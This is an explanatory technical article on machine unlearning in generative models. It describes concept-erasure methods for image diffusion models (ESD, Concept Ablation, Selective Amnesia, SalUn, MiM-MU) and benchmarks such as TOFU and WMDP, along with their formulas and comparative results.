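# Machine unlearning in generative models: removing concepts, redirecting unsafe content, and testing whether the knowledge is gone

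## What forgetting means for a generative model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen data, knowledge or abilities. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model because retraining a large image or language model from scratch without the unwanted material is far too expensive to repeat for every removal request. Unlearning is called concept erasure when the target is a concept, such as nudity or one painter's style, rather than a particular set of training examples.

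Machine unlearning predates generative AI. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) traces the idea to classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed it under that name in 2015. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and co-authors published SISA, a training scheme that reduces the retraining needed to delete data. SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the part that depended on it. The deletion is exact, but the method works only for models trained this way from the start, and large generative models generally are not.

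Around 2023, unlearning research turned to generative models. In *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit Jang and co-authors with first formalizing unlearning for language models. Jang and co-authors trained a model to be less likely to produce chosen sentences. The first methods for erasing concepts from image generators appeared in the same year.

### Who asks for it

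The first demand for unlearning came from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people require a company to delete their personal data, and California's Consumer Privacy Act gives businesses 45 days, extendable to 90, to respond to such a request. Lawyers still dispute whether these rights apply to a model trained on the data, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

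Rights holders want models to stop reproducing their works and characters, and some also object to the imitation of an artist's style. Musicians have joined them. Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy has opened an online hub of unlearning research for musicians. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), he warns that a company's promise to leave a song out of future training does not prove that its existing model has forgotten the song. The article is trade-press advocacy and tests no model, but the distinction between future and existing models is real.

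Developers have their own reasons to want unlearning, because image generators trained on web data can produce explicit pictures and language models may hold knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse, but determined users find ways round refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for unlearning, since even a jailbroken model, one whose refusals a user has defeated, cannot pass on knowledge it lacks. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought regulators and researchers together to discuss the subject. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the experts agreed developers did not yet routinely deploy unlearning and mostly relied on filters that block unwanted output.

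### How a prompt becomes an image

The image generators in this literature are mostly diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out the design on which the Stable Diffusion models are based. An example of a prompt for such a model is "A painting of a cat in Van Gogh style", from *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024).

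Training comes first. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, learns to compress each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent representation, and to restore the image from that grid. The training program then mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent representation of a captioned picture. How much noise depends on a step number $t$. A third network, the denoiser, receives the noisy result $z_t$, the step number and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and has to predict the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of that prediction:

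$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The denoiser learns Van Gogh's style, even though the formula has no term for style, because captions with "Van Gogh" accompany pictures of a certain look, and linking the name to the look helps it predict the noise.

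Image generation starts with a text encoder, which turns the prompt into $c$, a list of embeddings with one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The program then samples a latent grid of pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats this until a clean latent representation remains. The second half of the autoencoder turns that representation into an image.

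The prompt steers the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each position in the latent grid supplies a query vector $Q$, and each token of the prompt supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each token matches each position, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and each position receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those shares. One can plot each word's shares as a map. *A-STAR* (2023) does this for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and the map for each animal's name falls on the right animal. Two matrices of learned weights compute the keys and values from the embeddings. The prompt enters such a layer only through these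 matrices, so they are an obvious place to intervene.

One more ingredient decides how strongly the prompt counts. During training, the program replaces some captions at random with an empty marker, so the same denoiser also learns to predict noise without any prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, combine the two predictions at every step of generation. Rearranged, and with the step number left out, their formula reads

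$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction due to the prompt. With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, with $s = 1$ the model uses the ordinary prompted prediction, and with larger values it goes past that prediction in the same direction. For example, if the denoiser predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the combined prediction at $s = 5$ is 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces variety, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the models that adopted it. The bracket is also useful for unlearning because, with "Van Gogh" as the prompt, it isolates what the model associates with that name at a given step.

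The text encoder, the key and value matrices and the rest of the denoiser all contribute to how a model reproduces Van Gogh's style, so the weights contain no separate record of the style to delete. Unlearning methods differ in which of these components they change.

### How a language model stores a fact

A language model writes by predicting the next token from the tokens before it. Training on a question $q$ with the answer $a$ minimises the average

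$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token $a_i$ after the question and the earlier part of the answer. A token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Teaching a model that the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction means pushing this loss down on sentences to that effect.

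To make a prediction, the model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. They change with every input while the weights stay fixed, so a developer can try to make a model forget Montenegro by raising the loss on her sentences or by scrambling the activations that her name produces.

### Three aims under one name

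Suppose that a photographer withdraws consent for forty cat pictures in the training data of an image generator. The forty pictures are the forget set, the examples whose effect should go. The rest of the training data serves as the retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Success has a clear meaning here. The ideal result is the retrained reference model, which a developer would get by training from scratch without the forget set. Feng and colleagues give the standard definition. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full data, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ what remains. An unlearning procedure $U$, applied to the original model $\theta_0$, succeeds to within a tolerance $\delta$ if

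$$\text{Dis}\big(\Pr[U(\theta_0, D, D_f)]\;\|\;\Pr[A(D_r)]\big) \le \delta$$

where Dis measures the distance between two probability distributions. The definition compares distributions over models because training involves chance: two runs on the same data, with the examples in a different order, end in different weights.

Removing a painter's style from a model is different from removing specific training examples, because there is no list of examples to delete. Van Gogh's style appears in scans of his canvases, but also in posters, pastiches and snapshots from museum shops. Feng and colleagues therefore define the goal by the model's outputs. The unlearned model should have the lowest possible probability, over all prompts, of producing an image that contains the concept, while its other images stay the same. This definition assumes a perfect way to tell whether an image contains the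 concept, which doesn't exist. Early studies used a weaker criterion, which required only that the concept not appear when the prompt names it. A model can meet that criterion and still produce an image in Van Gogh's style when a prompt describes his brushwork.

The third aim is redirection, which maps an unsafe input, or the internal state it produces, to a safe one that otherwise has a similar meaning. For example, a request for a nude figure on a beach would yield a clothed figure on the same beach. The developer has to specify what the model should produce as well as what it should not, and a grey square or a refusal would count as a failure.

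Whatever its aim, an unlearning method may either remove information from the model's weights or only suppress it. After removal, the weights no longer contain the information in any recoverable form, a condition that some researchers define formally using information theory. After suppression, the model stops producing the content, but the information stays in its weights. A user who types prompts into a website may never notice the difference, but someone who can download the model and train it further may notice it quickly.

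Researchers disagree over whether the second and third aims count as unlearning. Bogen and colleagues think most methods for generative models only make unwanted outputs less likely and resemble alignment, the training of models to behave as their developers intend. At the July 2025 roundtable, some experts counted only retraining and changes to the weights as unlearning, while others also included output filters. The disagreement matters in practice because a regulator who hears "unlearned" may assume that a record was deleted when the developer has installed a filter.

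### Why deleting data does not settle what a model can draw

The reference model is by definition the right standard for removing the photographer's forty pictures. It can mislead when the goal is to remove a concept, because it may still produce that concept. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's artwork, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" yields a recognisable Mickey, because people had photographed the character at places such as Disney World and shared the snapshots. CommonCanvas is in effect the reference model for a request to delete all unlicensed Mickey Mouse pictures, so it fully satisfies that request even though it still generates the character.

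A more thorough developer would have deleted the snapshots of Mickey Mouse too, but a model can also generate a target when nothing resembling it remains in the data. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers can produce a particular number that was not in its training data. Similarly, a model that has learned masked heroes, spider webs and red-and-blue costumes can combine them into Spiderman when prompted. Removing those parts as well would mean deleting comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Bogen and colleagues conclude that any forget set for an open-ended concept is an arbitrary choice between deleting too little and deleting too much.

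They also argue that deleting data from a model cannot guarantee safe outputs. A user can put the deleted information back in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it. Someone with the missing knowledge can also put harmless outputs to harmful use. Conversely, a model that never outputs a person's medical record may still have learned from it, which matters if the law forbids that use of the record.

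This argument counts against guarantees, not against unlearning as such. Bogen and colleagues accept that deletion may make similar outputs less likely, and a large enough drop may be all that a developer needs. Experiments are needed to measure the drop. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, for example, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found that filtering images of children out of the training data gave limited protection when the developer kept the weights private and none when the weights were public.

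The argument challenges Li and colleagues' case for unlearning hazardous knowledge. A jailbroken model is harmless in their sense only if the knowledge is gone from the weights and the user cannot supply or rebuild the missing pieces. A method that only suppresses the knowledge leaves it in the weights, so it does not meet the first condition.

Feng and colleagues reject the reference model as a gold standard for generative models, even when the goal is to forget particular examples. They object that it can still generalise, that building it takes substantial resources, and that repeated runs produce different models, so there is no single reference to match. The last two problems shrink in a small enough experiment, and the most widely used test for language models takes advantage of this.

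### The measures

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. The researchers fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on the whole dataset, then use an unlearning method to erase 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from this dataset. Making a reference model also takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors.

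The central quantity in TOFU is the truth ratio, the average probability of several false answers (such as "Montenegro writes romance") divided by the probability of a reworded true one, with a correction for length. Maini and colleagues compute it for every question about the erased authors, with both the unlearned model and the reference model. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, and call the p-value the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that the test found a difference between the models, so the forgetting has failed. A high value means only that this test found no difference. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low measurement greatly reduces the score. *Grokked Models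 are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li and colleagues chose questions close to hazardous knowledge so that the test would reveal little of the hazardous knowledge itself. After successful unlearning, accuracy should fall towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing, while scores on general tests stay about the same. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. WMDP has no reference model, and its forget set, like its questions, is a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which still uses the benchmark,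 takes papers and documents from the hazardous fields as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Bogen and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions do not test whether the model can reason from missing information that a user supplies.

For images, the easiest measure to compute is CLIP similarity. CLIP turns a picture and a text into vectors of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between them shows how well they match. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports observed values from about zero to about 0.4 and multiplies them by 2.5 to fill the range up to one. After a model's knowledge of Van Gogh is erased, the similarity between new pictures and the words "Van Gogh style" should drop, but the similarity between other pictures and their prompts should not. The measure is less reliable on details. Hessel and colleagues tested it on a dataset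 by Shekhar and co-authors, who had replaced one noun in each caption with a wrong one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Classifier accuracy is a more direct measure. A separate network labels the style or object in each generated image, so the measure is only as reliable as the network's ability to recognise those categories. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, recognised the intended style in only 56.7% of generated images. In response, they built UnlearnCanvas, which has 20 kinds of object in 60 sharply distinct styles, and with it accuracy on generated images reached 98%. After erasing one style, they measure how often the classifier still detects it and how often the model still produces the other 59 styles and the 20 objects correctly.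 Explicit content can't be measured as precisely, because the usual test, a set of prompts known as I2P (inappropriate image prompts), has no agreed criterion for what counts as an unsafe image.

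## Retraining an image generator to avoid a concept

A developer who retrains a denoiser to avoid Van Gogh's style has to choose what the model should predict instead when a prompt contains his name. That choice largely determines what the model draws afterwards and how much its other abilities decline.

### Steering away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compute the new prediction from the model's own knowledge. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. The developer makes two copies of the denoiser, freezes the weights $\theta^*$ of one and trains the weights $\theta$ of the other. Each training step goes as follows:

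1. The trainable copy starts to generate an image from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, which leaves a half-denoised latent grid $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that grid twice, once with the prompt and once without it.
3. The training program takes the prediction without the prompt and subtracts $\eta$ times the difference that the prompt makes. The result is the target.
4. The program adjusts the trainable copy so that its prediction with the prompt moves towards the target.

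With the step number left out, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)]\big)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

A real prediction consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the frozen copy predicts (1, 0) without the prompt and (3, 2) with it, so the prompt makes a difference of (2, 2). With $\eta = 1$, the target is (1, 0) − (2, 2) = (−1, −2). With $\eta = 3$, it would be (−5, −6). Guidance enlarges the effect when a user generates an image. At a guidance strength of 2, the original model would use (1, 0) + 2 × (2, 2) = (5, 4). Suppose the retrained model has learned the target for $\eta = 1$ exactly and its unprompted prediction has not changed. It would then use (1, 0) + 2 × (−2, −2) = (−3, −4), so the name "Van Gogh" would push the picture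 away from his style.

The target follows from a rule about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want the new model to generate an image $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original model, that $x$ shows the concept. Take two images that the original model generates equally often, one with a probability of 0.9 of being a Van Gogh and the other with 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, the new model should generate the second 90 times as often as the first. Bayes' rule turns $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ into a ratio between the prompted and the unprompted image distributions. Noise predictions are, up to a factor, the gradients of the logarithms of those distributions, so taking gradients on both sides gives the target in the loss.

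### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues train only part of the denoiser. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. It removes Van Gogh's style from pictures whose prompts name him and leaves other styles almost unchanged, so it suits named artists. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to form a visual feature whether or not the prompt mentions it. When ESD-u was used to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed elements of that style from other painters' pictures. This broader effect helps with nudity, because many prompts that produce nude images never mention it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which proposes a method for a newer family of generators called flow-matching models, uses ESD as a baseline and still applies ESD-x to artists' styles and ESD-u to nudity.

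The main test of ESD-x was a user study with 13 participants, covering four artists and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Participants saw five real works and one more image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and works by a similar human artist 3.16. With ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each image away from a concept during generation without changing the model's weights.

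To test nudity removal, the researchers generated images from the 4,703 I2P prompts and ran a nudity detector on the results. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u cut this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, produced 417. That training run took 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas ESD takes 1,000 training steps on one image at a time.

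Whole classes of object were harder to erase. ESD-u erased ten classes, one per model, and a classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. Accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely by class. After ESD-u erased "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images, because the model had mostly removed the crosses and kept the buildings. Erasing "French horn" cut accuracy on that class to 0.4%, but reduced accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%.

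A larger $\eta$ erases more of the concept but also does more damage to other images. With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity cases and reduced accuracy on pictures of objects by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% but reduced accuracy by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same kind of target to autoregressive image generators, which build a picture token by token, and finds the same trade-off. The best setting depends on the model. On Liquid, values of 2 to 3 gave the best balance, while on EMU3-GEN, larger values erased more but sharply reduced image quality.

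Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD by counting what the model produced from ordinary prompts. A model that only suppresses a concept would score just as well, so these experiments can't establish their conclusion that ESD removes a concept permanently and makes the weights safe to distribute.

A second weakness is that the ESD target specifies a direction to avoid but not what should appear instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for tending to map erased concepts to completely unrelated content. In *Selective Amnesia*, for example, Heng and Soh (2023) found that after ESD-x erased Brad Pitt, 34.7% of the images from prompts with his name had no detectable face, up from 10.4% before.

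### Mapping the concept to a substitute

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, which lets the developer choose what the model generates in place of the target concept. The replacement, called an anchor, is a broader or similar concept. For example, "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat", and "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting".

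The developer first generates about 1,000 images from prompts that contain the substitute, such as "photo of a cat", then rewrites each prompt to name the concept: "photo of a Grumpy Cat". The training program adds noise to an image and asks the denoiser for two predictions, one for each version of the prompt. With $c$ for the prompt that names the concept and $c'$ for the one with the substitute, the loss is

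$$L_{\text{CA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c')] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the step, and sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the first prediction as fixed and changes only the second. If "painting" gives (1.5, 0.5) in the two-number example, the target for "Van Gogh painting" is also (1.5, 0.5). The full objective adds the ordinary denoising loss on the substitute's own images, because changing "Grumpy Cat" could otherwise alter "cat", which is part of the phrase.

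A simpler variant pairs the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats and trains on those pairs in the ordinary way. It learned more slowly and did no better. Both variants take about five minutes per concept. When prompts were spelled correctly, training only the concept's text embedding worked at least as well as training the cross-attention layers, but small spelling mistakes could bring the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers was more robust to these mistakes.

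The strongest result concerned eight pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised and would reproduce almost exactly. On the relevant prompts, training cut the share of generated images that closely matched the memorised picture from 60.1% to 0.3%. Training all the denoiser's weights worked best for this task. Concept Ablation did less well at separating an artist from his works. With "Van Gogh" mapped to "painting", the model could still produce some of his paintings when a prompt gave their titles. Kumari and colleagues also acknowledge that a user with the weights can teach the model the concept again.

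### The choice of substitute

Kumari and colleagues found their method robust to the choice of substitute, but "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", which both worked for Grumpy Cat, are close relatives of that concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* and found that the choice matters a good deal.

The researchers built a test set called NetFive from 25 ImageNet categories in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. For each category they generated 500 images and counted how often the right label appeared among a classifier's five best guesses. They first erased one category at a time by mapping it to the empty prompt. When they erased "English springer", its score fell to zero and the scores of the other dog breeds dropped sharply, while most unrelated categories hardly changed. The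 exceptions were "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church bell) and "oboe", whose scores dropped whichever category the researchers erased. Before any erasure, the model had drawn both correctly only about 60% of the time.

Next they erased one category in each group, trying seven different substitutes. A synonym, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", did the least damage to other categories but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best results in all five groups came from close relatives that are not synonyms, such as replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel" or "garbage truck" with "school bus".

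Picking such a relative by hand is impractical for a long list of concepts, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure:

$$\min_\theta \max_{c'} \left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c')\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c')\rVert^2\right]$$

The maximisation searches for the substitute that makes the sum largest, and the minimisation trains the model on it. A synonym makes the first term small, so the search avoids it. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is damaging, which are usually near neighbours because the damage stays local. The weight $\lambda$ is important because the first term alone would favour the most remote substitute possible. The search covers mixtures of several concepts' embeddings, so the program can improve the substitute step by step instead of trying every word.

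### Raising the loss on the concept

Gradient ascent looks like the most direct way to undo training. It takes pictures of the concept with their prompts and changes the weights so that the denoising loss goes up:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

This loss has no lower limit. If the true noise is (3, 2), a prediction of (1, 0) counts as some forgetting and a prediction of (300, −500) counts as far more, though it would ruin any image. As a baseline, Kumari and colleagues tried a version that stops rewarding errors above a set size and penalises any change from the original weights. With longer training it still produced increasingly noisy images, and it damaged related concepts more than Concept Ablation did. When R2D2 was the target, for example, BB8, another *Star Wars* robot, also changed.

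*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each method could remove one object in six styles while keeping it in all others. Gradient ascent removed the object from 97.8% of images in the six styles, but a classifier recognised it in only 1.1% of images in the styles that should have kept it. The classifier still recognised other objects in 97.7% of images.

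### Protecting the weights that matter

Heng and Soh started from a similar idea and ran into the same problem. They trained a small generator of handwritten digits to assign a lower likelihood to the digit 0. The generator went on drawing zeros, and its other digits deteriorated. Their remedy, Selective Amnesia, combines a substitute with two techniques from continual learning, the field that tries to keep networks from forgetting old tasks while they learn new ones. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

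$$L_{\text{SA}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x_s, c)] + \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x_r, c_r)]$$

where $\ell$ is the denoising loss. The first term trains the model to produce substitute images $x_s$ when the prompt names the concept. The last is rehearsal on images $x_r$ that the original model generated from other prompts $c_r$, so the developer does not need the original training data.

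The middle term penalizes changes to some weights more than others. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's fit to its own images is to changes in weight $i$. Moving a weight with $F_i = 10$ by 0.1 adds 0.05λ to the loss, while the same move adds only 0.0005λ for a weight with $F_i = 0.1$. Training therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on the existing images.

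Heng and Soh prove that training a model to the optimum on the substitute cannot raise the average log-likelihood it assigns to the original concept's images, and that this log-likelihood falls further the more distant the substitute is from the concept. The proof assumes that the original model fitted its data perfectly, and it does not show that the likelihood reaches zero. The result is a reason to choose a distant substitute, but Bui and colleagues found that a close one preserves more of the other concepts.

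On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers mapped "airplane" to random noise. The average probability that a classifier gave to "airplane" fell from 0.979 to 0.156. They measured image quality for the other classes with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set. A lower FID is better. It was 9.1 with rehearsal and 126 without it, so rehearsal accounted for much of the image quality in the other classes.

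Heng and Soh used pictures of an ordinary middle-aged man as the substitute for Brad Pitt. A celebrity detector's average score for Pitt, on images with a face, dropped from 0.606 to 0.075. ESD-x lowered the score further, to 0.020, but Selective Amnesia produced a face far more reliably, with only 5.8% of its images lacking one. Selective Amnesia was weaker on nudity. For the I2P prompts, the detector found 809 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 292 after Selective Amnesia and 133 after ESD-u. The remaining cases mostly came from prompts that named artistic styles or figures associated with nudity without mentioning it. Selective Amnesia also needs a lot of computing time, about 20 hours on four GPUs for one celebrity, although Heng and Soh think two GPUs could do it in six hours.

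### Subtracting what the model learned

Task vectors reverse the order of work. The developer first trains a copy of the model further on pictures of the concept, with the ordinary denoising loss, until it knows the concept even better. The task vector is the change in the weights, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{concept}} - \theta^*)$$

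If the extra training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, subtraction with $\alpha = 1$ sets it to 0.42. Feng and colleagues class the method as fine-grained, together with methods that locate and edit individual neurons. It needs no forgetting loss, so it cannot diverge as gradient ascent does. But it assumes that reversing the weight change reverses what the training taught, which is at best approximately true in a network whose layers interact. The 2026 comparisons by Xiao and colleagues and in the MiM-MU paper, discussed below, do not include it, so how it compares with current image methods is unclear.

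### Choosing which weights to update

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, restrict the training to weights that respond strongly to the concept. Their method, saliency unlearning, computes the gradient of the denoising loss on the forget set, which shows for each weight how much a small change would affect the loss. Weights whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold $\gamma$ may change and the rest stay fixed:

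$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(\,\lvert\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta^*)\rvert \ge \gamma\,\big)$$

The threshold is usually the median gradient size, so the method updates half of the weights. For four weights with gradients of size 0.90, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.10, the median is 0.25, so the method updates the first and third.

SalUn then trains those weights so that the prediction for the concept matches the prediction for some other concept $c'$, and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by $\beta$:

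$$L_{\text{SalUn}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

When Fan and colleagues replaced the mask with a random one, the model sometimes produced pure noise for the erased class and worse pictures of other classes, so choosing weights by their gradients does help. But although a large gradient shows that a weight matters to the concept, the weight may also matter to other concepts, so the retain loss has to limit the damage from changing shared weights.

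The main image test used the same ten object classes as the ESD paper. After SalUn, a classifier failed to find the erased class in 99.8% of the images, compared with 99.4% for ESD and 42.5% for Forget-Me-Not, a method that suppresses attention to the concept. The ESD figure is surprising because Gandikota and colleagues had reported that the erased class survived in 12.6% of ESD's images. For "church", they reported 54.2%, while Fan and colleagues found 1.4%. Different settings for ESD may explain the gap, and scores from 2023 depend on a method's configuration as well as the method itself.

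### Erasing without repair training

Concept Ablation, Selective Amnesia and SalUn all train partly on content the model should keep. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call this compensation and object that it repairs only what the developer thought to include. They used SalUn to erase Van Gogh's style, with the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas as compensation. The resulting model still drew other styles and everyday scenes, such as a kitchen, badly.

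Their alternative, MiM-MU, starts from a measure of how much of a concept an image contains. At a given noise level this is

$$I_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\rVert^2$$

If the words "Van Gogh" do not change the frozen model's noise prediction for a picture, the picture contains nothing of Van Gogh. In the two-number example, the difference between the predictions with and without those words is (2, 2), so $I_t$ is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. Adding up $I_t$ over all noise levels gives the mutual information between the concept and the image.

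Many models would bring it to zero, including one that draws only grey squares. Cheng and colleagues therefore look for the one that departs least from the original when the prompt names the concept. Information theory supplies the answer, which is to draw whatever the original model draws without a prompt. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{MiM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\rVert^2\right]$$

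and the target in the example is (1, 0). That is the ESD target with $\eta = 0$, although MiM-MU takes its noisy inputs from a fixed set of pictures of the concept, whereas ESD generates them as it goes. The information theory thus amounts to an argument for stopping at the unprompted prediction instead of going past it, and the gentler target is the reason why MiM-MU can do without repair.

Safe Self-Distillation, which Kim and co-authors proposed in 2023, has almost the same loss as MiM-MU, but its target is the unprompted prediction of the model being trained, so the target drifts as the weights change. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained longer with Safe Self-Distillation lost their ability to draw other content, while with MiM-MU that ability levelled off at a high value.

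### How the methods compare in 2026

Cheng and colleagues compare eleven methods on UnlearnCanvas. They remove one style or one object at a time and average the results over 50 styles and 20 objects. The table shows five of the methods, and all values are percentages except those in the last column.

| Method | Erased style absent | Other styles kept | Erased object absent | Other objects kept | FID |
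|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 54.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 61.1 |
| Safe Self-Distillation | 83.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 70.4 |
| MiM-MU | 80.1 | 94.0 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 49.1 |

Concept Ablation was very effective on memorised pictures in 2023, but it leaves the erased object in more than half of the images. ESD erases most thoroughly but loses nearly half of the other objects. SalUn has the best average accuracy. MiM-MU has the best image quality but leaves the concept in about one image in five, a rate that may be tolerable for a painter's style but would not be for explicit content.

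SalUn loses its lead when there is more than one concept to remove. With six styles to erase at once, it succeeded in 10.8% of the images and MiM-MU in 98.3%, although MiM-MU kept less of the remaining content (81.1% against 98.7%). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gradients of different styles partly cancel in SalUn's mask, and that a fixed share of trainable weights is too small for six targets. When they erased the styles one after another, SalUn's success on the first style fell from 84% to 64% by the sixth request, while MiM-MU's stayed at 98% or above. Both methods ended with accuracy below 70% on the remaining content. After eight passes of further training on other benchmark images that did not include the erased style, SalUn's success rate had dropped from 89% to 13% and MiM-MU's from 97% to 86%.

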